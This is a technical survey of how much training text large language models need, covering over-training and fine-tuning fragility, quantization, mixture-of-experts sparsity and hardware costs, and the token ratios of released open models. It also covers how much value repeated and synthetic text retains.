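The researchers named this catastrophic overtraining, a strong term for a drop of 2 or 3 percent. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens and depended on the task. For example, when they trained the model to handle images, its image score kept rising with more pretraining while some of its language scores fell. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter.

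Springer and colleagues argue that longer training makes a model's parameters more fragile. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. As training lengthened, the noisy versions improved at first, because the models improved faster than their fragility grew, but eventually got worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, produced the same pattern, and larger steps made the decline start earlier.

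A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning does less damage, but it can also leave the model worse at its new task. For models with 30 million parameters, Springer and colleagues used the learning rate that gave the best result on each of six new tasks. Even then, extending pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting general text for four of the tasks, and worse at the new task itself for two.

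They also worked out the mechanism for a much simpler network, with two linear layers of width d. The network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² from the error. If noise with variance γ² then disturbs every parameter, it also corrupts the new pattern, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the error. Learning the pattern therefore lowers the disturbed network's error only if σ is larger than 2dγ². Late in training only weak patterns are left, and learning them raises that error.

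Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the OLMo-1B comparison doesn't separate the effect of more training from the effect of a lower learning rate. All the copies came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the copies with more training also had lower learning rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the harm. Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for roughly 10 trillion tokens and lowered it only at the end. The damage from fine-tuning rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall, after more than 3,000 tokens per parameter.

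The learning rate matters because it affects how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance Δ, the loss on general text rises by roughly

½ × κ × Δ²,

where κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Large training steps are unstable where the curvature is high, so they keep the model in flatter regions. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the curvature tends to climb until it reaches about 2/η. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore allows ten times the curvature, and the same fine-tuning step can do ten times the damage.

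The learning rate can't be the whole explanation. In their controlled experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in every run, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, saw the same growth in models of 20 to 150 million parameters, though the two studies share some authors. Rofin and colleagues blame the learning rate "rather than token budget alone" but say their evidence does not establish cause. Both factors probably contribute, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in a large model.

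Developers can avoid much of the damage without using less text. Watts and colleagues tested a training method that steers the parameters toward flat regions. Before each update, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the update from there. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on code. Fine-tuning raised the loss on general text by 0.5 after standard training, but by only 0.1 after training with the new method. The method roughly doubles the compute of each step, but it works even when used only near the end of training. They applied it to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. This reduced the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 percent and would have added only about 1 percent to the total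 compute.

Leaving the learning rate high may be simpler still. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times what the dense rule prescribes. The model with a constant learning rate finished pretraining with a loss 0.048 higher than the best of the others, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.7 points higher on average than any model whose learning rate had fallen. They compared schedules, not amounts of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a constant learning rate removes the turning point or only delays it.

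It is less clear whether this harm occurs in commercial models. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. No published experiment at that size and ratio compares how models with different amounts of pretraining perform after fine-tuning. The closest evidence is from Apertus, an open model with the same number of parameters and training tokens. Rofin and colleagues estimated that its curvature held steady while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. Small commercial models trained in the usual way may well lose some performance to this effect, but developers test their models after fine-tuning and would notice a serious decline.

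Even at face value, the OLMo-1B result allows a lot of over-training. Its turning point, at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, is 125 times the ratio in the dense rule. By the approximate rule k = (1 + q)³, a developer would want to over-train that much only if serving the model took four times as much compute as training it. Villalobos and colleagues consider a factor of 5 reasonable for the largest models, which is far below this limit.

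### Storing parameters at low precision

A developer can shrink a finished model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization. The chips then read a quarter as much data for each token they generate, which makes answers faster and cheaper. Over-training has the same purpose, so it would be less attractive if it conflicted with quantization.

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that quantization raised a model's loss by more when the model had trained on more text. This held at every model size they tried. The increase was smaller for larger models trained on the same text, and it grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. They concluded that if a model will be quantized after training, then past some number of tokens, more training text makes the quantized version worse. They suggested that a model trained on more text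 packs more information into each parameter, so rounding the parameter loses more.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the learning rate again explains much of this. They quantized hundreds of training checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the error from quantization rose quickly at the start of training, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. The models they tested included Apertus, which reached the same ratio of training tokens to parameters as the smallest Llama 3 model.

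They then trained their own 160-million-parameter model, ending the run at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens and lowering the learning rate each time. The quantization error was about the same at every length. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with its original schedule, in which the learning rate falls throughout the run, and reproduced the original result. When they instead kept the learning rate constant until a short decline at the end, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. Since the smaller model still got somewhat worse, the amount of training text may matter when a model is very small relative to it.

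Small changes to training can also reduce the damage from quantization. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the parameters of several copies saved during one run with a constant learning rate. When stored at 3 bits, the averaged model did better than any of the models whose learning rate they had lowered. The flat-seeking method of Watts and colleagues cut the damage from 4-bit storage by 40 percent in the OLMo model. A developer who plans to quantize therefore has more reason to change the training schedule than to use less training text.

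### The cost of sparsity on a real cluster

Fixed-compute comparisons count every operation equally, and by that measure more sparsity is always better within the tested range. At 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the law that Sarkar and colleagues fitted gives the lowest loss at the highest sparsity it covers, where 98.5 percent of the parameters are inactive. The law includes a penalty that grows without limit as the active share approaches zero, so the trend must eventually reverse, but the experiments did not reach that point.

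Developers pay for chips by the hour, and sparse models waste more of those hours than dense ones. The experts are spread over many chips, so in every layer each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to come back. Dividing the tokens among many experts also leaves each expert with a small batch, which chips process inefficiently.

To estimate these overheads, Sarkar and colleagues timed individual operations on Nvidia B200 chips and combined the timings into a model of a whole training run. For a cluster of 512 chips, the model predicts that the sparsest design takes 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. Using narrower experts adds a similar slowdown.

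With these costs included, the best sparsity falls to an intermediate value. For example, a developer with 32 chips for five days could not complete 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP with any design more than 96 percent idle. The best design for that cluster has a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest design. Sarkar and colleagues repeated the search for training times of 10 to 40 days and clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips. The best idle share stayed between 91.5 and 96.3 percent, with no clear trend as the budget grew.

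With 256 chips for 20 days, the best design the search found was a model with 14.5 billion active parameters and 95.6 percent of its parameters idle, trained on 1.42 trillion tokens. A less sparse model would have completed 58 percent more operations in the same time but ended with a higher loss. The token count is 2.2 times what the rule for dense models gives for the same compute, in line with the doubling found in fixed-compute experiments. The agreement is weak support, because the search only covered designs with up to 150 tokens per active parameter.

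The intermediate optimum is a prediction. Sarkar and colleagues checked the approach with four real training runs. The table gives each run's speed relative to the fastest, with speed measured as the share of the chips' peak computing speed that went into useful operations.

| Idle parameters | Total parameters | Expert width relative to a dense network | Predicted speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
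| 96.6% | 250 billion | one quarter | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 95.6% | 126 billion | one eighth | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 87.2% | 66 billion | one quarter | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 88.9% | 66 billion | one half | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The predictions rank the models correctly but overstate the differences between them. The 250-billion-parameter model and the 87.2-percent-idle model have the same depth, active parameters and expert width, and differ only in their number of experts per layer (128 and 32, respectively). The sparser model was predicted to take 56 percent longer per operation but took only 8 percent longer. This pair may be unusual, since predictions of absolute speed were within 15 percent on average in separate tests. But if sparsity generally slows models less than predicted, the best idle share for a given cluster is probably higher than the search found.

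Of the two leading models in these runs, the sparser one did better against the other when they were compared by hardware time instead of operations. The less sparse model was slower mainly because its experts were narrower. The runs therefore support considering hardware when choosing a design, but they do not show that an intermediate level of sparsity is best.

The difference has a moderate effect on the demand for text. By Sarkar and colleagues' law, going from 95 to 98.5 percent idle at fixed compute would multiply the best token count by about 1.5, but hardware overhead removes some or all of that increase. Slower operations also reduce the compute a cluster can complete in the time available. Since tokens grow with the square root of compute, a 1.7-fold slowdown reduces the token count by a factor of about 1.3.

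Memory is another limit. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text. Total parameters predicted the loss much better than active parameters. For a given number of total parameters, though, using more of the experts on each token gave a lower loss. In their fitted law, going from one active expert in eight to one in 32 raises the loss by 2.5 percent if total parameters and the number of experts stay the same.

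The less sparse models also used more compute, because every model trained on the same text. The comparison is therefore of little use to a developer who is short of compute. It is more relevant to one who has used all the available memory and text but still has compute to spare. For that developer, Liew and colleagues' finding supports a larger active share, which requires no extra text.

### Reasoning and the ratio to total parameters

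Very sparse models may also reason less well than expected from their loss. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Taishi Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts while keeping the active parameters fixed always lowered the pretraining loss and improved scores on trivia and common-sense questions, which Nakamura and colleagues class as memorization. Scores on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell as the number of experts grew. In a separate set of models trained mostly on code, programming scores showed a similar reversal once the active part of the model was large.

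Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, while memorization kept improving as that ratio fell. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that when a model has too many experts, each one gets too little training text. With 2 of 8 experts active, each expert processes an average of about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens. With 2 of 256 active, the average is about 1 billion, which may be enough for an expert to store facts but not to learn how to solve problems.

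Computation per token seems to matter as well. At the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, models that used more experts on each token did better at mathematics. Abnar and colleagues suspected that too little computation per token also explained their sparser models' weakness in reading comprehension. Nakamura and colleagues fine-tuned their models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and separately had them answer each problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised the scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than their loss would suggest.

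For a sparse model, applying the dense rule of 20 tokens per parameter to total parameters calls for a very different amount of text than applying it to active parameters. Compute depends on active parameters multiplied by tokens, so the ratio of tokens to active parameters shows how a developer divides compute between model size and text. The ratio of tokens to total parameters measures how much text is available to train each stored parameter. It equals the ratio to active parameters multiplied by the share of parameters that are active, so the two ratios are the same only in a dense model.

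The hypothetical alternative to Llama 3.1 405B has 70 billion active parameters, 2 trillion in total, and 15 trillion training tokens. That is about 215 tokens per active parameter, over ten times the 20 tokens per parameter in the rule for dense models, but only 7.5 per total parameter. To reach 20 per total parameter, the developer could raise the training text to 40 trillion tokens, or keep the same text and cut the total to 750 billion parameters, about 91 percent of which would still be idle for any given token.

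Training a sparse model for better reasoning takes much more text than training it only for the lowest loss. If 95 percent of the model's parameters are idle, 20 tokens per total parameter means 400 per active parameter. At fixed compute, that takes √20, or about 4.5, times as many tokens as the dense rule, compared with about twice as many when the developer aims only for the lowest loss. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the higher ratio requires 82 trillion tokens. A developer with plenty of text might accept this for better reasoning, while one short of text would build a less sparse model.

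The figure of 20 is much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. Every model in a given set trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio varied only with model size. A peak at 20 tokens per total parameter is therefore also a peak at about 6 billion total parameters, and we can't tell from the results which would hold for a larger dataset. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more text could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too. Training the same models on 250 billion tokens would test whether the ratio or the total size determines the peak. If the ratio does, the best total size for mathematics should double to about 12 billion parameters.

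## Token ratios of released models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish how much text they trained on. Most large open-weight models released since 2024 were trained on more than ten times the tokens per active parameter that the dense rule gives, and a few on more than a hundred times. In mixture-of-experts models, part of that excess comes from their sparse design, which suits a higher ratio of tokens to active parameters.

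### Published token counts

Epoch AI lists parameters and training tokens for open models up to July 2025. Most figures for later models come from developers' reports or from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table that quotes them. The compute column is 6 × active parameters × tokens for every model, so it can differ slightly from developers' own figures.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
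|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| DBRX | 2024 | 36 billion | 132 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 333 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 73 billion | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 248 |
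| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 17 billion | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2,353 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 17 billion | 400 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,294 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,125 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,636 |
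| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 484 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 32 billion | 355 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 719 |
| Trinity Large | 2025 | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,308 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 953 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 713 |
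| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 673 |

Some of these tokens represent images. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026), so the model's token ratio overstates how much text it was trained on. The Llama 4 models also accept images as input.

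Alibaba released Qwen models with about 72 billion parameters in November 2023, June 2024 and September 2024, trained on 3, 7 and 18 trillion tokens respectively. The ratio of tokens to parameters thus rose from 42 to 96 to 248 in ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the growth in this ratio across open models at 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025.

The largest models have since fallen behind that pace. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter at the end of 2024. Growth of 3.1-fold a year would have raised the ratio above 1,200 by the end of 2025, but DeepSeek-V3's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 673. GLM-5 has almost the same ratio as GLM-4.5 because its developer, Zhipu, increased both the training text and the active parameters by about a quarter.

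Small models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 per parameter for the smallest model, with its 0.6 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) similarly describes two models of very different size trained on nearly equal amounts of text. Google gave its smaller Gemma 3 models less text, from 14 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model down to 2 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter model, but the ratio is still about four times as high for the smallest model as for the largest.

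Several developers of open models don't publish token counts. The tracker lists the counts for Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral Large 2, Grok-1, Command-R+ and Jamba 1.5 Large as undisclosed. Epoch AI gives 29 trillion tokens for Mistral Large 2, but that is close to what its compute estimate implies for a model of that size, so it is probably not independent evidence.

The token count is also missing for Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, but no number of training tokens. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a detailed summary of the technical report, doesn't give one either, though it says that Moonshot retuned the token ratio for the new design. Kimi K3 would have needed about 50 trillion tokens at Kimi K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, or about 10 trillion at 100 tokens per active parameter.

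A new model version doesn't always mean a new dataset. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) attributes the differences between the two models to longer post-training, the stage that follows pretraining.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally kept the token counts of their leading models secret. Outside estimates of compute aren't enough to work out these counts, because the same compute is consistent with very different amounts of text. Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* lists 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. That would mean about 10 trillion tokens under the dense rule and 47 trillion at DeepSeek-V3's ratio. Every 2025 and 2026 model in the table above used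 less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so published ratios are weak direct evidence about models trained with a hundred times as much.

### Comparing models trained with different compute

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B trained on nearly the same amount of text, but DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute. It therefore processed about 11 times as many tokens per FLOP.

That comparison exaggerates how unusual DeepSeek-V3 is. Compute is 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a model processes 1/(6N) tokens per FLOP, and any model with fewer active parameters processes more. Even two compute-optimal models differ on this measure if their compute budgets differ. If DeepSeek and Meta had both followed the dense rule with the compute they used, DeepSeek's model would still have processed 3.4 times as many tokens per FLOP as Meta's.

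A fairer test compares each model with a dense-rule model of equal compute. A model with token ratio r trains on √(rC/6) tokens and the dense-rule model on √(20C/6), so the excess is

√(r/20).

| Model | Tokens | Dense-rule tokens at the same compute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 11.2 trillion | 1.4× |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 3.3× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 4.5× |
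| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 4.9× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 5.8× |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 6.0× |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 36 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 9.0× |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 10.8× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 11.1× |

DeepSeek-V3's excess is 3.2 times Llama 3.1 405B's. The remaining factor of 3.4 in the cruder comparison comes from DeepSeek-V3's smaller budget. Llama 3 70B is a dense model, but its excess is closer to DeepSeek-V3's than to Llama 3.1 405B's, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that a model is sparse.

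Ratios are much lower when tokens are divided by total rather than active parameters. The tracker divides by total parameters, and Epoch AI lists both ratios. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to the dense rule but isn't comparable with it, and Kimi K2 has 15.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 21, is also close to the level of about 20 at which Nakamura and colleagues found the best mathematics scores. But GLM-5 has 38 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 113, so developers don't seem to share a target of about 20.

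The active parameter count can also mislead when a model uses its parameters more than once per token. *Think Twice* (2026) describes Metis-1.6, two small models, built by a single researcher, that run every token through the same layers twice. The larger one, Logos, has 1.18 billion active parameters per pass and trained on 1.02 trillion tokens. That is 864 tokens per active parameter, but the second pass doubles the compute per token, so the figure to compare with single-pass models is about 432.

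Logos trained on about a twelfth as many tokens as the median for comparison models that disclose their counts, yet it came seventh of 17 on average across 40 tests. A fifth of its tokens went to fine-tuning, so it is a poor guide to what pretraining text alone can do. The result still suggests that small models could perform adequately with much less text than most are trained on.

### Splitting the ratio into sparsity and over-training

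DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 is 20 times the dense rule. To find how much of that is over-training, write the ratio as

r = 20 × s × k,

where s is the sparse optimum divided by the dense one and k is the over-training factor. For DeepSeek-V3, s × k is 20.

About 94 percent of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are inactive on any one token. In the equal-compute curves of Abnar and colleagues, the best ratio for models about this sparse is five to six times the dense one, or 100 to 120 tokens per active parameter. Relative to that optimum, DeepSeek-V3's over-training factor is 3.3 to 4.

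With DeepSeek-V3's training compute, a model sized by the rule for dense models would train on 3.3 trillion tokens, and a compute-optimal sparse model would train on 7.4 to 8.1 trillion. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion. Sparsity thus multiplies the amount of training text by 2.2 to 2.4, and over-training multiplies it by another 1.8 to 2. By the approximate rule k = (1 + q)³, this much over-training would suit a developer who expected serving to take about half as much compute as training, a modest amount of serving for a popular model.

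The split depends heavily on which scaling law we use to calculate the sparse optimum. All the laws come from experiments that used far less compute than DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Estimate of the sparse optimum | Best tokens per active parameter | DeepSeek-V3's over-training factor |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues, measured 5- to 6-fold increase, held constant | 100 to 120 | 3.3 to 4 |
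| Tian and colleagues, increase over dense applied to the dense rule | 94 | 4.2 |
| Twice the tokens of the dense rule | 80 | 5 |
| Tian and colleagues, sparse law used directly | 56 | 7 |
| Wan and colleagues, sparse law used directly | 23 | 18 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, increase over dense applied to the dense rule | 13 | 30 |

The two results from Tian and colleagues differ because their dense law gives about 12 tokens per parameter at this compute, not 20. Their sparse law gives 4.7 times that. The bottom row is weak evidence because its fitted exponents give implausible results at high compute. Wan and colleagues' law is more credible because their design is about as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, but it relies on extrapolating a small difference in exponents over four orders of magnitude in compute.

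The dense baseline matters as much as the effect of sparsity. If the best dense ratio at this scale were 40 tokens per parameter, close to the one Meta acted on for Llama 3.1 405B, the sparse optimum would be 200 to 240 and DeepSeek-V3 would be over-trained by a factor of 2 at most. But DeepSeek's own earlier experiments gave an exponent of 0.47, which implies about 13 tokens per parameter for a dense model with this much compute, and an over-training factor of 5 to 6. Those experiments are more relevant because the best ratio depends on the data, though DeepSeek had changed its dataset by the time it trained V3. An over-training factor between 3 and 7 is a fair summary for DeepSeek-V3, and the upper half of that range is at least as likely as the lower.

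Over-training explains much more of the ratio in smaller models. If the best ratio for the DeepSeek-V4 models is also 100 to 120, the over-training factor is about 6 for V4-Pro and more than 20 for V4-Flash. Both are somewhat sparser than DeepSeek-V3, so these factors may be a little too high. Only 84 percent of Llama 4 Scout's parameters are idle, and sparsity might raise its best ratio threefold, to 60. Its over-training factor would then be about 40. Dense models need no adjustment for sparsity, and their factors are 2 for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 for Llama 3 70B and 56 for Qwen3-32B.

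The token ratios of DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro are consistent with the factor of 5 in over-training that Villalobos and colleagues considered reasonable for the largest models, but neither model was trained with close to the most compute available.

### Whether datasets are still growing

A developer can raise the token ratio by shrinking the model, so a rising ratio doesn't by itself mean that datasets are growing. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is ten times that of Llama 3.1 405B, though it was trained on slightly less text.

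Datasets grew quickly until the spring of 2025. The largest disclosed dataset went from 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to 18 trillion that September and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. None of the 2026 models in the table exceeds that. If the largest dataset had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3.1 405B, in line with the longer trend that Villalobos and colleagues measured, it would have reached about 90 trillion tokens by mid-2026.

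Some developers have kept adding text, though. DeepSeek used 8.1 trillion tokens for V2 in May 2024, 14.8 trillion for V3 that December and 33 trillion for V4-Pro in 2026. Zhipu went from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 in about seven months. *GLM-5* (2026) divides training into a base run on 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning first, and a separate stage called mid-training. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI used about 6 trillion tokens for each of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and Google used 14 trillion for its largest Gemma 3 model, up from 13 trillion for the largest Gemma 2.

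These figures fit a slowdown in dataset growth, with companies that had less text catching up to 30 to 40 trillion tokens. They could also reflect a change in which developers publish their token counts. The developers with the most compute have the most reason to collect larger datasets, and most of them keep their counts secret. Public figures therefore can't show whether the largest datasets have stopped growing.

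### Synthetic and repeated text

A token count usually covers every token the model processed, including repeats and synthetic tokens, which another model wrote. Neither kind draws on new human writing in the way the standard forecast assumes.

Few developers state what share of their training text is synthetic, and the stated shares vary widely. Meta used no text written by other language models in pretraining Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens, of which 40 percent came from synthetic text and another 15 percent from rewritten web pages. The French company Pleias trained two very small models entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

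Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, is the best-documented large example of a model trained on synthetic text. Of its 17 trillion training tokens, more than 8 trillion are synthetic, including 6.5 trillion of web-style text and 800 billion of code. If the model processed each synthetic token once, about 9 trillion tokens came from other sources. Counting only those would lower its ratio from 1,308 to roughly 690 tokens per active parameter, close to GLM-5's ratio with all tokens counted.

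Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano trained on 25 trillion tokens. About 2.1 trillion of them, or 8 percent, came from using a Qwen3 model to rephrase web pages in five different ways. That figure counts only text added since the previous Nemotron, so the full share of rephrased text may be higher.

DeepSeek does not say what share of V4's training data is synthetic. It filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages to avoid training on too much machine-written text, and it added data from agents' work during mid-training. The corpus holds "more than 32T tokens", about as many as each of the two V4 models processed, so neither model can have gone through the whole corpus much more than once, although some documents may appear in it several times.

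Repetition is even harder to measure. OLMo 2's largest model made about one and a half passes through its data to reach 6 trillion tokens, so the dataset held about 4 trillion. Epoch AI lists a single pass for most recent models, but for at least one of them, Qwen-72B, it says this is an assumption. The published totals are best read as upper limits on the amount of distinct text. Kimi K2.5's 15 trillion tokens of additional training could include much of the text already used to train Kimi K2.

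*Kimi K2* (2025) describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited, and Moonshot used synthetic data to get more from the tokens it had. The model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, only about a twentieth of the estimated effective stock. The shortage was of high-quality text, which can run short well before text in general does.

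## Whether repeated text can meet the extra demand

A high token ratio strains the supply of text only if the extra tokens have to be new. A developer can make several passes over the same text, and in most experiments about four passes reduced performance only slightly. Repetition harms over-trained dense models no more than compute-optimal ones. It harms mixture-of-experts models more, because their idle parameters give them more room to memorize the text. When text is so scarce that training needs many passes, the best design has more active parameters and a lower token ratio, so the demand for tokens falls.

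### How quickly repeated tokens lose value

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues gave the standard account of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025, first published in 2023). They trained over 400 dense models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes. In one series, they trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on a fixed set of text. Up to four passes lowered the loss almost as much as new text would have. The benefit then fell quickly, and by about 40 passes further repetition no longer helped.

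They replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. D′ is the amount of new text that would be as useful as all the passes combined. While R is much smaller than R*, repeated tokens are worth nearly as much as new ones. When R equals R*, they are worth 63 percent as much on average. D′ never exceeds U × (1 + R*), however many passes the developer makes.

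Suppose a developer trains a model on four passes over 50 trillion distinct tokens, or 200 trillion in total. How much new text those passes are worth depends on R*, which later teams have estimated on their own data. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found 4.4 for dense models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found 7.8 with the usual amount of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and 14 with ten times as much. The same paper got 23.8 when it refitted the formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues.

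| Estimate | R* | Value of the four passes in new tokens | Most that any number of passes could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, dense models | 4.4 | 159 trillion | 270 trillion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, usual weight decay | 7.8 | 174 trillion | 440 trillion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14 | 185 trillion | 750 trillion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, refit of the earlier runs | 23.8 | 191 trillion | 1,240 trillion |

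The estimates of R* differ more than fivefold, but the resulting values of four passes differ by only about 20 percent. With an exponent of one third, four passes over 50 trillion tokens give a text penalty 2 to 8 percent higher than 200 trillion new tokens would. In a compute-optimal model, that raises the reducible loss by 1 to 4 percent. The 50 trillion tokens must be distinct, whereas the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition.

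The last column is much less reliable because the formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and removed most such runs before fitting the formula.

### Overfitting and the best number of passes

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its predictions on other text get worse. This is called overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and found that larger models overfit sooner. Their law counts repeated tokens as fully useful but adds a separate penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

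P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 with the usual weight decay. This one-constant penalty explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among their repeated runs, against 58 percent for the effective-data formula.

Under the law, the best number of passes falls as model size grows, because an extra pass lowers the text penalty by the same amount for every model but causes more overfitting in larger ones. For 200 million distinct tokens, the law's most detailed version puts the best number at about 8 for a model with 250 million parameters and between 3 and 4 for one with a billion. Strong weight decay raises those numbers to about 13 and 5.

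Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, also used 200 million tokens and measured the best number of passes directly, tuning it together with the learning rate and weight decay for each model size. The best number was 16 passes for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and 8 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. The largest models needed weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. Loss fell steadily as models grew with the extra weight decay, but without it the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one.

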